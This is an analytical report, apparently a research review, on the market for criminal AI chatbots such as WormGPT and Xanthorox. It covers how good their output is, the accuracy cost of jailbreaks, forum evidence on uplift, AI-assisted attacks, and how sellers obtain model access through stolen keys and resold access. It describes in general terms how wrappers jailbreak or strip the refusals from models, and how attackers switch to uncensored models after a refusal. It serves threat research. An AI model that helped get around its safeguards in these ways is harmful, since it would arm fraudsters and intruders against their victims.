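- SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) reports a count of mentions by the security company KELA.
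- Bitsight found that "chatter" about AI agents had risen by 67 percent, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*.
- Белый (2026), in *Теневой профит*, puts ready-made AI services at 34 percent of offers on criminal forums, a figure that includes tools for deepfakes and fake voice messages.
- Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026.

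Flashpoint's total averages about 3.7 million posts a month, nearly 2,500 times Halcyon's figure for February, so the two companies can't have been measuring the same thing. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* notes heavy spamming on the channels where sellers advertise, and each repeated post can add to the total.

User counts are much rarer and smaller. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* reports an estimate by the security company Group-IB that several sellers of self-hosted criminal models have just over 1,000 users combined. Even this may overstate the number of paying customers, since only about 5 percent of the people registered with the leaked Mistral service had paid. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* cautions that "advertising does not mean adoption" and says nobody can yet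 reliably measure even the share of criminal products that use AI.

### The share of scams is unknown

No census shows what share of criminal chatbots are scams. A census would require listing the services on sale, buying from every seller and identifying the model behind each working chatbot. The closest available figure comes from Lin and colleagues, who paid ten sellers and received nothing from three. Even if those sellers had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and the market has changed since 2023. Estimates of how many working services are sold with false claims about their origin would be no more reliable, because investigators tend to pick famous names and sellers whose claims already look doubtful.

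## How good is the output when the services are tested?

A buyer who receives a working chatbot may still find its answers poor. A fair test would give the same tasks to the criminal service, the model it probably runs on and a free open-weight model. Comparing the service with its underlying model would show what the seller has added or lost, and comparing it with the free model would show whether customers gain anything by paying.

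The testers would also have to run the code, because code can look right and still fail. Researchers at the security company Netskope tested malware written by ordinary language models. GPT-3.5 produced malicious scripts immediately, but TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that the code failed basic tests in realistic conditions.

None of the main tests of criminal chatbots since 2025 meets all these conditions.

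### Xanthorox, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Sancho and colleagues tested Xanthorox on writing code, providing information and role play. They asked for two programs, one that loads a hidden payload and one that disguises code on a website. Xanthorox wrote both as requested, with clear comments and instructions. The researchers judged the code good enough to use directly or build on, but they don't describe running it or giving Gemini the same tasks.

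Xanthorox was worse at providing information. Without internet access, it couldn't look up companies or people, and it lacked information about fairly recent security flaws. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords to offer, but it would write code for sorting stolen data. The researchers tried the role play only briefly and found that it would discuss violence and sex without restriction. They concluded that Xanthorox fell short of its advertising and was only as capable as its underlying model.

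In November 2025, Unit 42 published examples from two other services. WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note and a script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer. KawaiiGPT wrote a fake bank email, a ransom note, and scripts for stealing saved emails and for moving to another computer on a network. Unit 42 calls the scripts functional but doesn't report running them against a target or comparing them with another model's output.

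The examples are also fairly basic. KawaiiGPT's script for moving between computers logs in as a legitimate user, so the attacker must already have a valid login. Its bank email is an urgent request to verify an account, a kind of message that people in Lin and colleagues' study tended to distrust. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* reports that Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said internal tests suggested much of the malware from such tools was still detectable and less advanced than code from some other AI-assisted attacks. Unit 42's published examples therefore show mainly that the two chatbots don't refuse such requests.

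### Forescout's comparison

Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout ran the closest thing to a fair test, giving the same four tasks to open-weight models, underground services and commercial products. Two tasks were to find a flaw in about 350 lines of code. The other two were to write a working exploit for a small, deliberately vulnerable program, and for these the researchers ran the chatbot's code and reported errors back to it. Each model had up to five attempts at a task and normally had to pass the easier exploit task before trying the harder one.

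The table shows how many gave a fully correct answer.

| Group | Tested | First flaw found | Second flaw found | Easier exploit worked | Harder exploit worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Underground services | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Commercial products | 17 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Six underground services produced a working version of the easier exploit: four chatbots on the FlowGPT website, WeaponizedGPT (which used GPT-4 Turbo) and a Telegram bot called WormGPT (which used GPT-4o). WeaponizedGPT needed only two rounds of corrections.

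Forescout concluded that commercial products performed best, but the table only partly supports this. The underground services did about as well on the easier exploit and better on the second flaw. The commercial group included several specialised hacking products that did badly. Its clearest advantage was on the harder exploit, but only five underground services tried that one, so their five failures don't prove much. Forescout's headline failure rate of 93 percent for the harder exploit also counts as failures 28 models that never attempted it.

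The poor result for open-weight models depends on how Forescout grouped them. It ran the 16 models in its open-weight group on its own equipment in compressed form, and many were small. It used DeepSeek V3 online and counted it as commercial, although anyone can download it. DeepSeek V3 was one of the three models that passed the harder exploit task, so the best open-weight model did better than every underground service.

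Forescout tested only free versions of the underground services and could not properly test 12 of the 23 it found. Seven were abandoned Telegram bots, some advertised with "lifetime access" for up to $300. Three sellers agreed to enter one request about the harder exploit and send back part of the answer, but none of the answers solved it.

Forescout repeated the tasks in 2026 with eight newer models, none of them from the underground, because it found no convincing candidates there. It considered buying the coding version of Xanthorox, which cost $8,000 a year or $2,800 for a one-month trial. It decided not to after the seller produced no reviews and admitted that it was unrealistic to expect better results than those from the leading AI companies.

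All eight models found both flaws. Four wrote the easier exploit, and two, including the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, wrote the harder one. Some of the improvement since 2025 came from better tools, because the 2026 models could run commands themselves, whereas in 2025 a researcher carried out the steps that each model suggested.

### Why a wrapper usually does no better than its backend

A wrapper's success rate depends on how often the jailbreak works, how accurate the backend model normally is, and how much the jailbreak reduces that accuracy. Suppose a model normally solves 60 percent of a set of tasks. If the jailbreak works on 80 percent of requests and lowers the model's accuracy by a tenth, to 54 percent, the customer gets a correct answer about 43 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.54). A good system prompt might improve the answers slightly, but it can't give the model knowledge or reasoning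 ability it lacks.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a jailbreak costs. It is hard to mark an answer to a dangerous question, so they made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke them and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that is lost on the questions the model does answer:

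Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 94 percent of a set of school maths questions correctly. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that share by 91 percent, to about 8 percent. In another experiment from the same study, a jailbroken model answered 7 kilograms to a maths question about drug shipments when the correct answer was 20. A criminal who saw only that the model had stopped refusing might easily trust such an answer.

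Other jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of the output. One was an instruction in the system prompt, where criminal wrappers also put their jailbreaks. The comparison isn't exact, because the instruction only had to cancel another instruction that the researchers had added, not a company's real guardrails.

A later study by Anthropic researchers found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with as much time to reason as possible, lost 7.7 percent. The jailbreak most effective at getting past Anthropic's filters reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2 percent. Across all models, the loss was larger on questions that needed the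 most reasoning (21.8 percent) than on those that mainly tested memory (12 percent).

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models. Part of the difference may come from the choice of jailbreaks. The ones that reduced accuracy most in their study used a second AI model to rewrite the question, which can lose information that even a strong model can't recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates instead. They also reported the best result from ten ways of asking each question, so an ordinary customer would probably lose more accuracy than they measured. Still, a wrapper around a leading model probably keeps most of that model's accuracy when the jailbreak works.

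Removing refusals from an open-weight model does little damage to its general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six models before and after refusals were removed, using 1,000 questions on many subjects. Five models' scores changed by less than one percentage point, and the sixth model's score fell from 74.7 to 72.6 percent.

A general-knowledge test can miss other kinds of damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that multi-step maths is more sensitive because one small error can spoil every later step. The same could apply to a long program. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that models whose refusals had been removed also made different decisions on a task that the original models had never refused, so a seller can't assume that an uncensored model is otherwise unchanged. The altered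 Gemma model expressed less confidence than the original, while the altered Qwen model expressed more.

Fine-tuning could make a service better than the model it started from. Forescout says fine-tuned models beat similar general-purpose ones in its 2025 test, but WhiteRabbitNeo, the clearest example of a fine-tuned hacking service, failed all four tasks.

### What customers lose through old models and poor interfaces

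A service doesn't always perform as well as the model it runs on. In early 2025, one of the WormGPT bots that Forescout tested still ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the generation of model that many sellers had used in 2023. Another service, DarkGPT 2, used Google's Gemini but failed every task it tried, although all three Gemini models found the first flaw when Forescout used them directly. Both bots treated each message as a new conversation, so they no longer had the code they were supposed to examine.

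Telegram limits messages to 4,096 characters. The programs in the flaw-finding tasks had about 350 lines, too long for a single message. Users had to split the code, and the bots then missed flaws or reported ones that didn't exist. A bot called EvilGPT 2 found both flaws but allowed only two messages a day, too few for the back-and-forth needed to correct an exploit.

FlowGPT's website treated some special characters as formatting and removed them from the answers, which damaged code for the harder exploit. A user could have received a broken program even if the model's answer was right.

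Some of the underlying models' guardrails also remained. DarkGPT 3 refused to write the easier exploit, and the WormGPT bot on GPT-4o refused during one attempt at the harder one. A third WormGPT bot, based on Grok, gave textbook examples instead of a working exploit, although Grok 3 succeeded when Forescout used it directly. This is close to a fair comparison, but Forescout doesn't say which version of Grok the bot used.

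### When tools make a service more useful

A seller can improve a service by connecting the model to other software. Web search would have let Xanthorox answer questions about recent security flaws. Agent software lets the model run code, read the error messages and try again, so the customer doesn't have to.

Forescout used RAPTOR, a free set of agents that combines Claude with ordinary code scanners, to look for flaws in OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of many Wi-Fi networks. RAPTOR produced 72 warnings and discarded 66 as false alarms. Another agent tested the remaining six on a working copy of OpenNDS and rejected four. The other two were real flaws that nobody had reported before.

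Good tools can also reduce the need for the best model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a system in which one agent assigns work to others and records what they have tried. The system found new flaws with commercial Claude models and with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model.

Tools don't help in every case. RAPTOR missed a serious flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 had found from a simple request, because the scanners couldn't follow data between two programming languages. Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exploit task that an earlier Gemini had passed with a researcher's help. When it worked alone, small typing errors sometimes led it to abandon its plan.

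Jailbreaks may also degrade a model's performance more in long tasks than in single answers. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 as an agent by an average of 40 percent.

Several criminal services advertise agents, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Sancho and colleagues couldn't test Xanthorox's agent, Agentex, which is supposed to turn a request into a finished program. Its demonstration video suggests it runs on the customer's computer and gets its code from the main chatbot. An agent like this could save an inexperienced customer a lot of work, even if a more skilled one could assemble something similar for free.

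### Why old results date quickly

A wrapper improves when its backend does, as long as the jailbreak still works, so a test result can soon be out of date. During three months of testing in 2025, Forescout saw tasks become easier for new models. Free models are improving too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A service with an older backend may therefore be worse than a free model that customers could run themselves, if they have the hardware.

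Better backends can also be harder to jailbreak. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 14 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

Multiplying the share of requests answered by the success rate gives 5.7 percent for Sol and 5.4 percent for Astra. On those figures, a seller who switched to Astra would gain nothing on the easy challenges. This is only an illustration because the two tests used different requests. But a seller who found one reliable jailbreak for Astra could get most of its extra ability.

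AISI has measured how well AI models can attack computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended practice network. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had beaten Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

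In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. No security team was there to stop the attack, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Safeguards greatly limit what the public can get from a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while a version for approved security professionals answered 95 percent. No criminal service has been shown to offer either Astra model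 with its safeguards off, or anything of comparable ability.

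## Have these services made criminals more capable in practice?

Whether a criminal chatbot makes someone more capable depends on what they would otherwise use. People can already use ChatGPT, and on criminal forums they can get ready-made scripts, phishing templates and fake websites, follow tutorials, or hire someone to do the work.

Whether a criminal chatbot makes someone more capable depends on the alternative. Suppose a beginner can't write a password-stealing program alone, but can do it in ten hours with a criminal chatbot or eleven with an ordinary one. The criminal chatbot gives him an ability he lacked on his own, but saves only an hour over the ordinary chatbot. If he could download a better program from a forum in ten minutes, using the criminal chatbot would waste most of a day. Laboratory tests mostly show what a service can write, so they reveal little about how it compares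 with ready-made tools.

Uplift can also mean greater volume. A fraudster who sends ten times as many emails can do more harm even if the emails are no better.

### What criminals tell each other about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked in criminals' own conversations for signs that AI had made them more capable. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. One matching post was enough to include a whole thread, so some of these threads barely concern AI.

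They then used topic modelling, in which software groups threads with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, of which the researchers analyzed 11 about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are too low because the software could not place every thread; on six forum boards devoted to AI, it left 43.7 percent ungrouped. A separate search by name found fewer than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any time, far fewer than for ChatGPT.

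The researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and used an open-weight language model to select the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's selections were irrelevant, and the rest were mostly long discussions of coding. If the researchers had read only the model's selections, they would have missed more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples.

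Hughes and colleagues use the term "Dark AI" for services like WormGPT that sellers advertise as jailbroken or retrained for crime. Until late 2024, developers advertised new services on most of the major forums, and many members asked for free access. Very few described doing anything useful with them. Others speculated about the future of AI crime, posted chats in which the service discussed illegal subjects in general terms, or complained that it couldn't produce usable code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these services to learn to hack or to build working tools.

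Requests for access, like adverts, are weak evidence of use. Hughes and colleagues compare the excitement about Dark AI to other ways newcomers act like hackers, such as buying trivial hacking kits or installing Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. These habits help people feel part of the community but have little to do with actually committing crime.

Two smaller studies had similar findings. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor network. Of about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, only 0.30 percent mentioned AI. General terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" had 968 matches, compared with 109 for criminal brands such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The real gap is probably smaller, because the search covered only five criminal brands and left out Xanthorox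 and Kriminal.

The hacking community on Dread produced 62 percent of the posts and comments about AI, while the communities for bank fraud and money laundering produced eight between them. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their findings only partly support the common claim that AI has lowered the barriers to cybercrime. However, a fraudster can use AI to write to victims without discussing it in these communities.

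*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025. WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT together accounted for 60 percent of product mentions, according to Help Net Security, so the old names were still prominent two years after Morais closed the original WormGPT. But forum members complained about short-lived services and worried that sellers were logging what they typed. Hughes and colleagues say the study found very little successful adoption of custom criminal models, which matches their own results.

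### Why skilled users gained more than beginners

Some forum members did find AI useful, mostly mainstream chatbots. They used it for general programming, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects, instead of looking up error messages and copying code from websites. One member spent an hour trying ten scripts for handling email, then asked ChatGPT, which can write such scripts without a jailbreak and produced a working one the first time.

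Experienced members said users had to know enough to ask the right questions and spot mistakes. When one person posted a method for hiding malware using DeepSeek, another replied that criminals who worked like this would make a security analyst's job easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of AI discovering new security flaws or making malware harder to detect.

Some researchers argue that coding was never the main obstacle to cybercrime. Most cybercrime relies on existing scripts, and a beginner can copy one more easily than supervise a chatbot writing a new one. Criminals also have to avoid detection, manage customers and turn what they steal into money. Many newcomers join hacking forums for company. Members who wanted to learn from other hackers were annoyed when chatbot-written posts began to fill the discussions.

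AI made more difference to schemes that were already automated and earned only a little from each victim or page view. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run social media bots and talk to the targets of romance scams. These schemes still took work and often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. People who sold AI-written e-books, for example, had to edit them. One member who sold content under a false identity said he answered customers in a cloned voice and occasionally made video calls with a faked face. He had bought equipment and software over several months to do it.

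The study also found evidence that guardrails work. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some moved to DeepSeek, which they considered less strict, or to open-weight models run on their own machines. A jailbreak keeps working on a downloaded model, but members found these models slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails create enough trouble and expense to limit large-scale misuse by beginners.

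Paid services are supposed to spare customers that trouble, but the threads contain little sign that customers benefited.

### AI coding spreads in 2026

The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The added threads appeared at roughly four times the earlier monthly rate. If the archive covered the same forums throughout, people were talking about AI far more, although the search terms also match ordinary conversation.

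From January 2026, large numbers of forum members adopted Claude for coding, as the software industry was doing. They mainly used it for the ordinary code behind an illegal business, such as a website, and much less for code specific to cybercrime. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. More people also found they had built programs they couldn't maintain.

AI-assisted coding did not make most members richer. Members announced finished projects and then complained that nobody would pay for them. Others reported lower prices and less freelance work. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new baseline because an advantage that every competitor also has may save time without raising anyone's income. They also saw more scams involving fake access to Claude. Agents mostly handled dull administrative work and ran bots.

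These findings are less certain than the earlier ones. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, and 548 of them came from a set selected by a language model. They had already warned that this kind of selection misrepresents what forum members usually do, so the threads are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

### What the forums can't show

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so the results don't cover invitation-only groups, organised criminals who talk privately, or hackers who work for governments. Successful users may also stay silent because competitors could copy them.

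Hughes and colleagues respond that a useful method usually creates a market in guides, tools and services. They found such activity around spam websites and fake accounts but not around AI-assisted hacking. This argument is reasonable for techniques that many people could use, but weaker for branded chatbots sold on Telegram, because customers may discuss them there. The researchers accept that some communities may have left the forums.

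A decline in discussion can also mean either that a method works or that people have lost interest in it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to methods that worked well enough to need little further discussion. Discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024 too, which they interpret as a loss of interest. The content of the threads is more informative than the amount of discussion, because members reported results from AI-written articles and almost none from Dark AI.

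### Attacks that used AI

By autumn 2026, there was stronger evidence that AI was helping attackers. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model operate hacking tools by itself. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen the rise since September and that it affected organisations in several sectors. Attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal API resellers.

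The NCSC said the tools these agents used offered "no new capability" and that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. It also said the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the uplift is in speed and scale. An agent can search a network exhaustively, learn from its failures and keep going at little cost. Someone who could already break into badly protected companies can now look for many more of them. However, the agents generate a lot of detectable activity, and the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

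Martin gives no figures for the rise, and the evidence is very recent. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's longer-term view is consistent with the November report. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. It had earlier predicted that, in the period to 2027, most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

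Martin's account of the November report names six frameworks, which were originally tools for authorised security testing, but no branded criminal chatbot. Illegal resellers are part of the market for criminal AI, but an attacker who buys resold access to a model and connects it to a free framework does not need a chatbot such as WormGPT.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk by adding points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

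Sixty-nine percent of users wanted help developing attack tools, usually malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, the activity most closely linked to a high score. Requests for help with stages that follow a break-in, such as finding other accounts on the network, became more common during the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample, because Anthropic chose those with enough detail to classify.

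The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation (0.28²). The score measures how worrying someone's activity is and doesn't show whether the attack worked, so a beginner who asks for dangerous help can score highly and still fail. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the forum study, although it appears to.

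Cisco Talos had more information about results. In August 2026, it published cases based on prompt logs that AI coding programs had left on computers. The table includes three of these cases, along with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and the attack on the European Commission that Martin mentions.

| Attack | AI the attacker used | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding websites with traffic | A model with guardrails | Basic tool finished; user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs | Cisco Talos |
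| Password and key theft by a French speaker | A coding agent | 9,180 machines on the target list; data from 54 | Cisco Talos |
| Attacks on Telegram apps by a Spanish speaker | A model that refused, then an uncensored one | Data on more than 1,300 users copied from one app | Cisco Talos |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Government and infrastructure targets compromised | Guru and colleagues |
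| European Commission, October 2026 | Reportedly the Artex framework; model not named | Commission compromised | Martin |

None of these accounts mentions a branded criminal chatbot. Lin and colleagues also found no sign that the services they tested were used in real attacks in 2023. In the espionage campaign, the attackers connected Claude Code to free security-testing tools and let it carry out much of the operation. The first model the Spanish speaker tried refused to help, so he switched to an uncensored one.

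These investigators could easily have missed branded services, so the absence of such services from their findings is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic sees only people who use Claude. Using a Telegram bot doesn't create the logs that Talos collected. Investigators may identify the framework from traces of an attack without learning who supplied the model. A banned Claude account could even belong to somebody running a wrapper, though 80 percent of the users in Anthropic's analysis had used Claude Code, which suggests most were working with the model directly.

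The Talos cases also show how much an attacker's existing ability matters. The person with the Android TVs understood little about programming and needed constant help to fix his tool. In another case, a tester who spoke Brazilian Portuguese had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. More skilled operators built systems that ran whole attacks without supervision.

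Criminals can also use AI without gaining much from it. A Turkish speaker had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency and used AI to manage his servers, but Talos found no conversations linking AI to the mining tools. Investigators who counted this as an AI-enabled attack might credit the model with something the attacker did himself.

Talos and the forum researchers agree about skill but disagree about how well guardrails work. Talos found that guardrails gave little protection and that models often accepted users' unproven claims that they had permission. The two groups studied different people. Someone whose logs contain a working tool has usually persisted, while the forums also include many people who gave up. The Android TV case supports both views, since the model wrote a basic tool, then treated the work as suspicious and resisted repeated requests to improve it.

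### Are branded chatbots an entry point for beginners?

This evidence could plausibly mean that branded services matter little even as AI becomes more important to crime, or that they matter because they give people without skill a way to start.

The first explanation fits the hacking cases better. Attackers used mainstream models, uncensored models and free frameworks, and forum members increasingly chose Claude for their coding. ReliaQuest found that the underground market concentrates on access to AI rather than building new tools. Resellers can still operate in such a market, but their customers have little reason to care about the brand.

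The best argument for the second explanation is that refusals hinder beginners more than experts. The man with the Android TVs spent much of his time arguing with the model. A chatbot that always complied would have spared him that, but it would not have taught him to fix the tool, and he had already got the basic version of it from a model with guardrails. The beginners in the forum study wanted access to Dark AI but did not report success with it.

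The entry-point explanation is more plausible for fraud. Someone who needs a convincing email doesn't have to test code or understand a network, and may never mention the email on a forum. But ordinary chatbots write such emails too, so the extra benefit could still be small. The evidence about fraudsters who use branded services is too limited to settle the question.

Branded chatbots might also attract people to crime without making them more capable. A teenager could join a forum to ask for WormGPT, find it disappointing, and then learn from the other members. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers value the community, which is consistent with this, but they did not follow individual members from their first request to a later crime.

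AI companies could provide some of the missing evidence. A company that found a wrapper running on its model could check whether beginners progressed to working attacks or gave up after a few messages. Investigators could also match a service's leaked customer database with police records to see what happened after it closed. If the service was an important entry point, attacks by its less skilled customers should have fallen, unless they quickly found a replacement.

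A randomised trial could measure uplift more directly. Researchers would randomly assign beginners to use a branded criminal service, a mainstream chatbot, or ready-made tools and tutorials, then give them all the same tasks on an isolated practice network. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show what the criminal service adds, and comparing each with the third group would show whether either chatbot improves on what forums already offer. To find out whether these services lead people to attempt crimes, researchers would need interviews with offenders or evidence from their devices.

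## Where do sellers get access to commercial models, and can providers cut it off?

A seller who builds a wrapper needs continuing access to a commercial model, through their own account or someone else's. The AI company can close an account within minutes of identifying it, but identifying it is harder, and a seller who expects to lose accounts can keep spares.

### Paid accounts, free trials and stolen keys

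Some sellers pay for access. Kriminal's code links to billing pages where account holders buy credit, and a seller who relied on stolen keys would have little use for those links. Kriminal's seller may have registered under a false name. A provider that asks new customers only for an email address, a phone number and a payment card has little chance of spotting a fake business.

Programs can open accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a hacking group it links to China had tried to use a free program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The program supposedly also gets past the puzzles and text-message codes that companies use to keep out bots. Google connects such programs with free-trial abuse, in which people use a model until the trial ends or the company bans them, then open a new account. Google doesn't say how many accounts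 the group obtained or connect the group with any chatbot, but a chatbot seller could download the same program.

When a seller uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the usage. The security company Sysdig uses the term LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or unprotected systems. Researchers documented the first cases in mid-2024.

Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises a Google investigation in which one group collected companies' keys from public code and tested them with requests too small for the victims' monitoring to detect. Another group used a fake sign-up page to persuade people to paste in a login token, which shows a website that the user has already signed in. The thieves could then get in without the password or the second login check.

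Thieves also target software that holds many keys. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers regularly stole keys from poorly secured gateways, programs that give users one connection to several companies' models. In March, a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used programs, including the gateway LiteLLM, to steal credentials from companies that installed them. Google thinks the LiteLLM attack may have exposed many AI keys.

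Even a company that doesn't use AI can be billed for it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which intruders entered a company's cloud account and switched on an AI service the company had never used.

Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The security company Pillar Security traced them to a campaign that found unprotected AI systems, tested them and sold access. The number is evidence that people persistently look for such systems, but it doesn't measure how many real companies had access stolen, because the targets were decoys.

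### Resold access

Often one criminal steals a key and another sells access to it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports Google's finding that some criminals break in, while others run "LLM mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. A mixer measures how much each subscriber uses and hides where the requests come from.

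One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026), and Google believes Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit. The low price alone would be weak evidence of this, because a seller can also undercut the provider by sharing one subscription among several customers. But Google also linked the service to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night would have needed to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill.

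The requests and the charges probably don't cover the same period. If 500,000 requests had cost $1 million, each would have cost $2, more than 250 times the 0.75 cents estimated earlier for a Kriminal message. Some requests from coding agents are very long, but Google says the worst days cost victims more than $100,000, so the bill probably built up over several days.

A chatbot seller could buy access from a mixer that uses a key stolen from a bank. The AI company would then record the bank as the customer, and the seller might not know whose key he was using. Sellers can also use lawful intermediaries, as Kriminal does with OpenRouter.

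Nobody has published figures on which source of access criminal chatbots use most. Kriminal appears to pay for at least some of its access, though SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that Kriminal's route to Claude is unknown. Google hasn't said whether Xanthorox's accounts were paid, free or stolen. The evidence about mixers doesn't show which source is most common either, because many of their customers may just want cheap AI. David became suspicious after seeing Reddit threads that offered "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month.

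### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected credentials that customers had exposed on public websites. Some members wrote software for reaching the models and getting around their guardrails, and others supplied it to users, who made prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The business worked much like those that sell criminal chatbots, although its main product was images.

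Microsoft revoked the group's access and, in December 2024, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, and Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the service. Members began guessing which of them Microsoft had identified. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members.

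In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad, and had announced no arrests.

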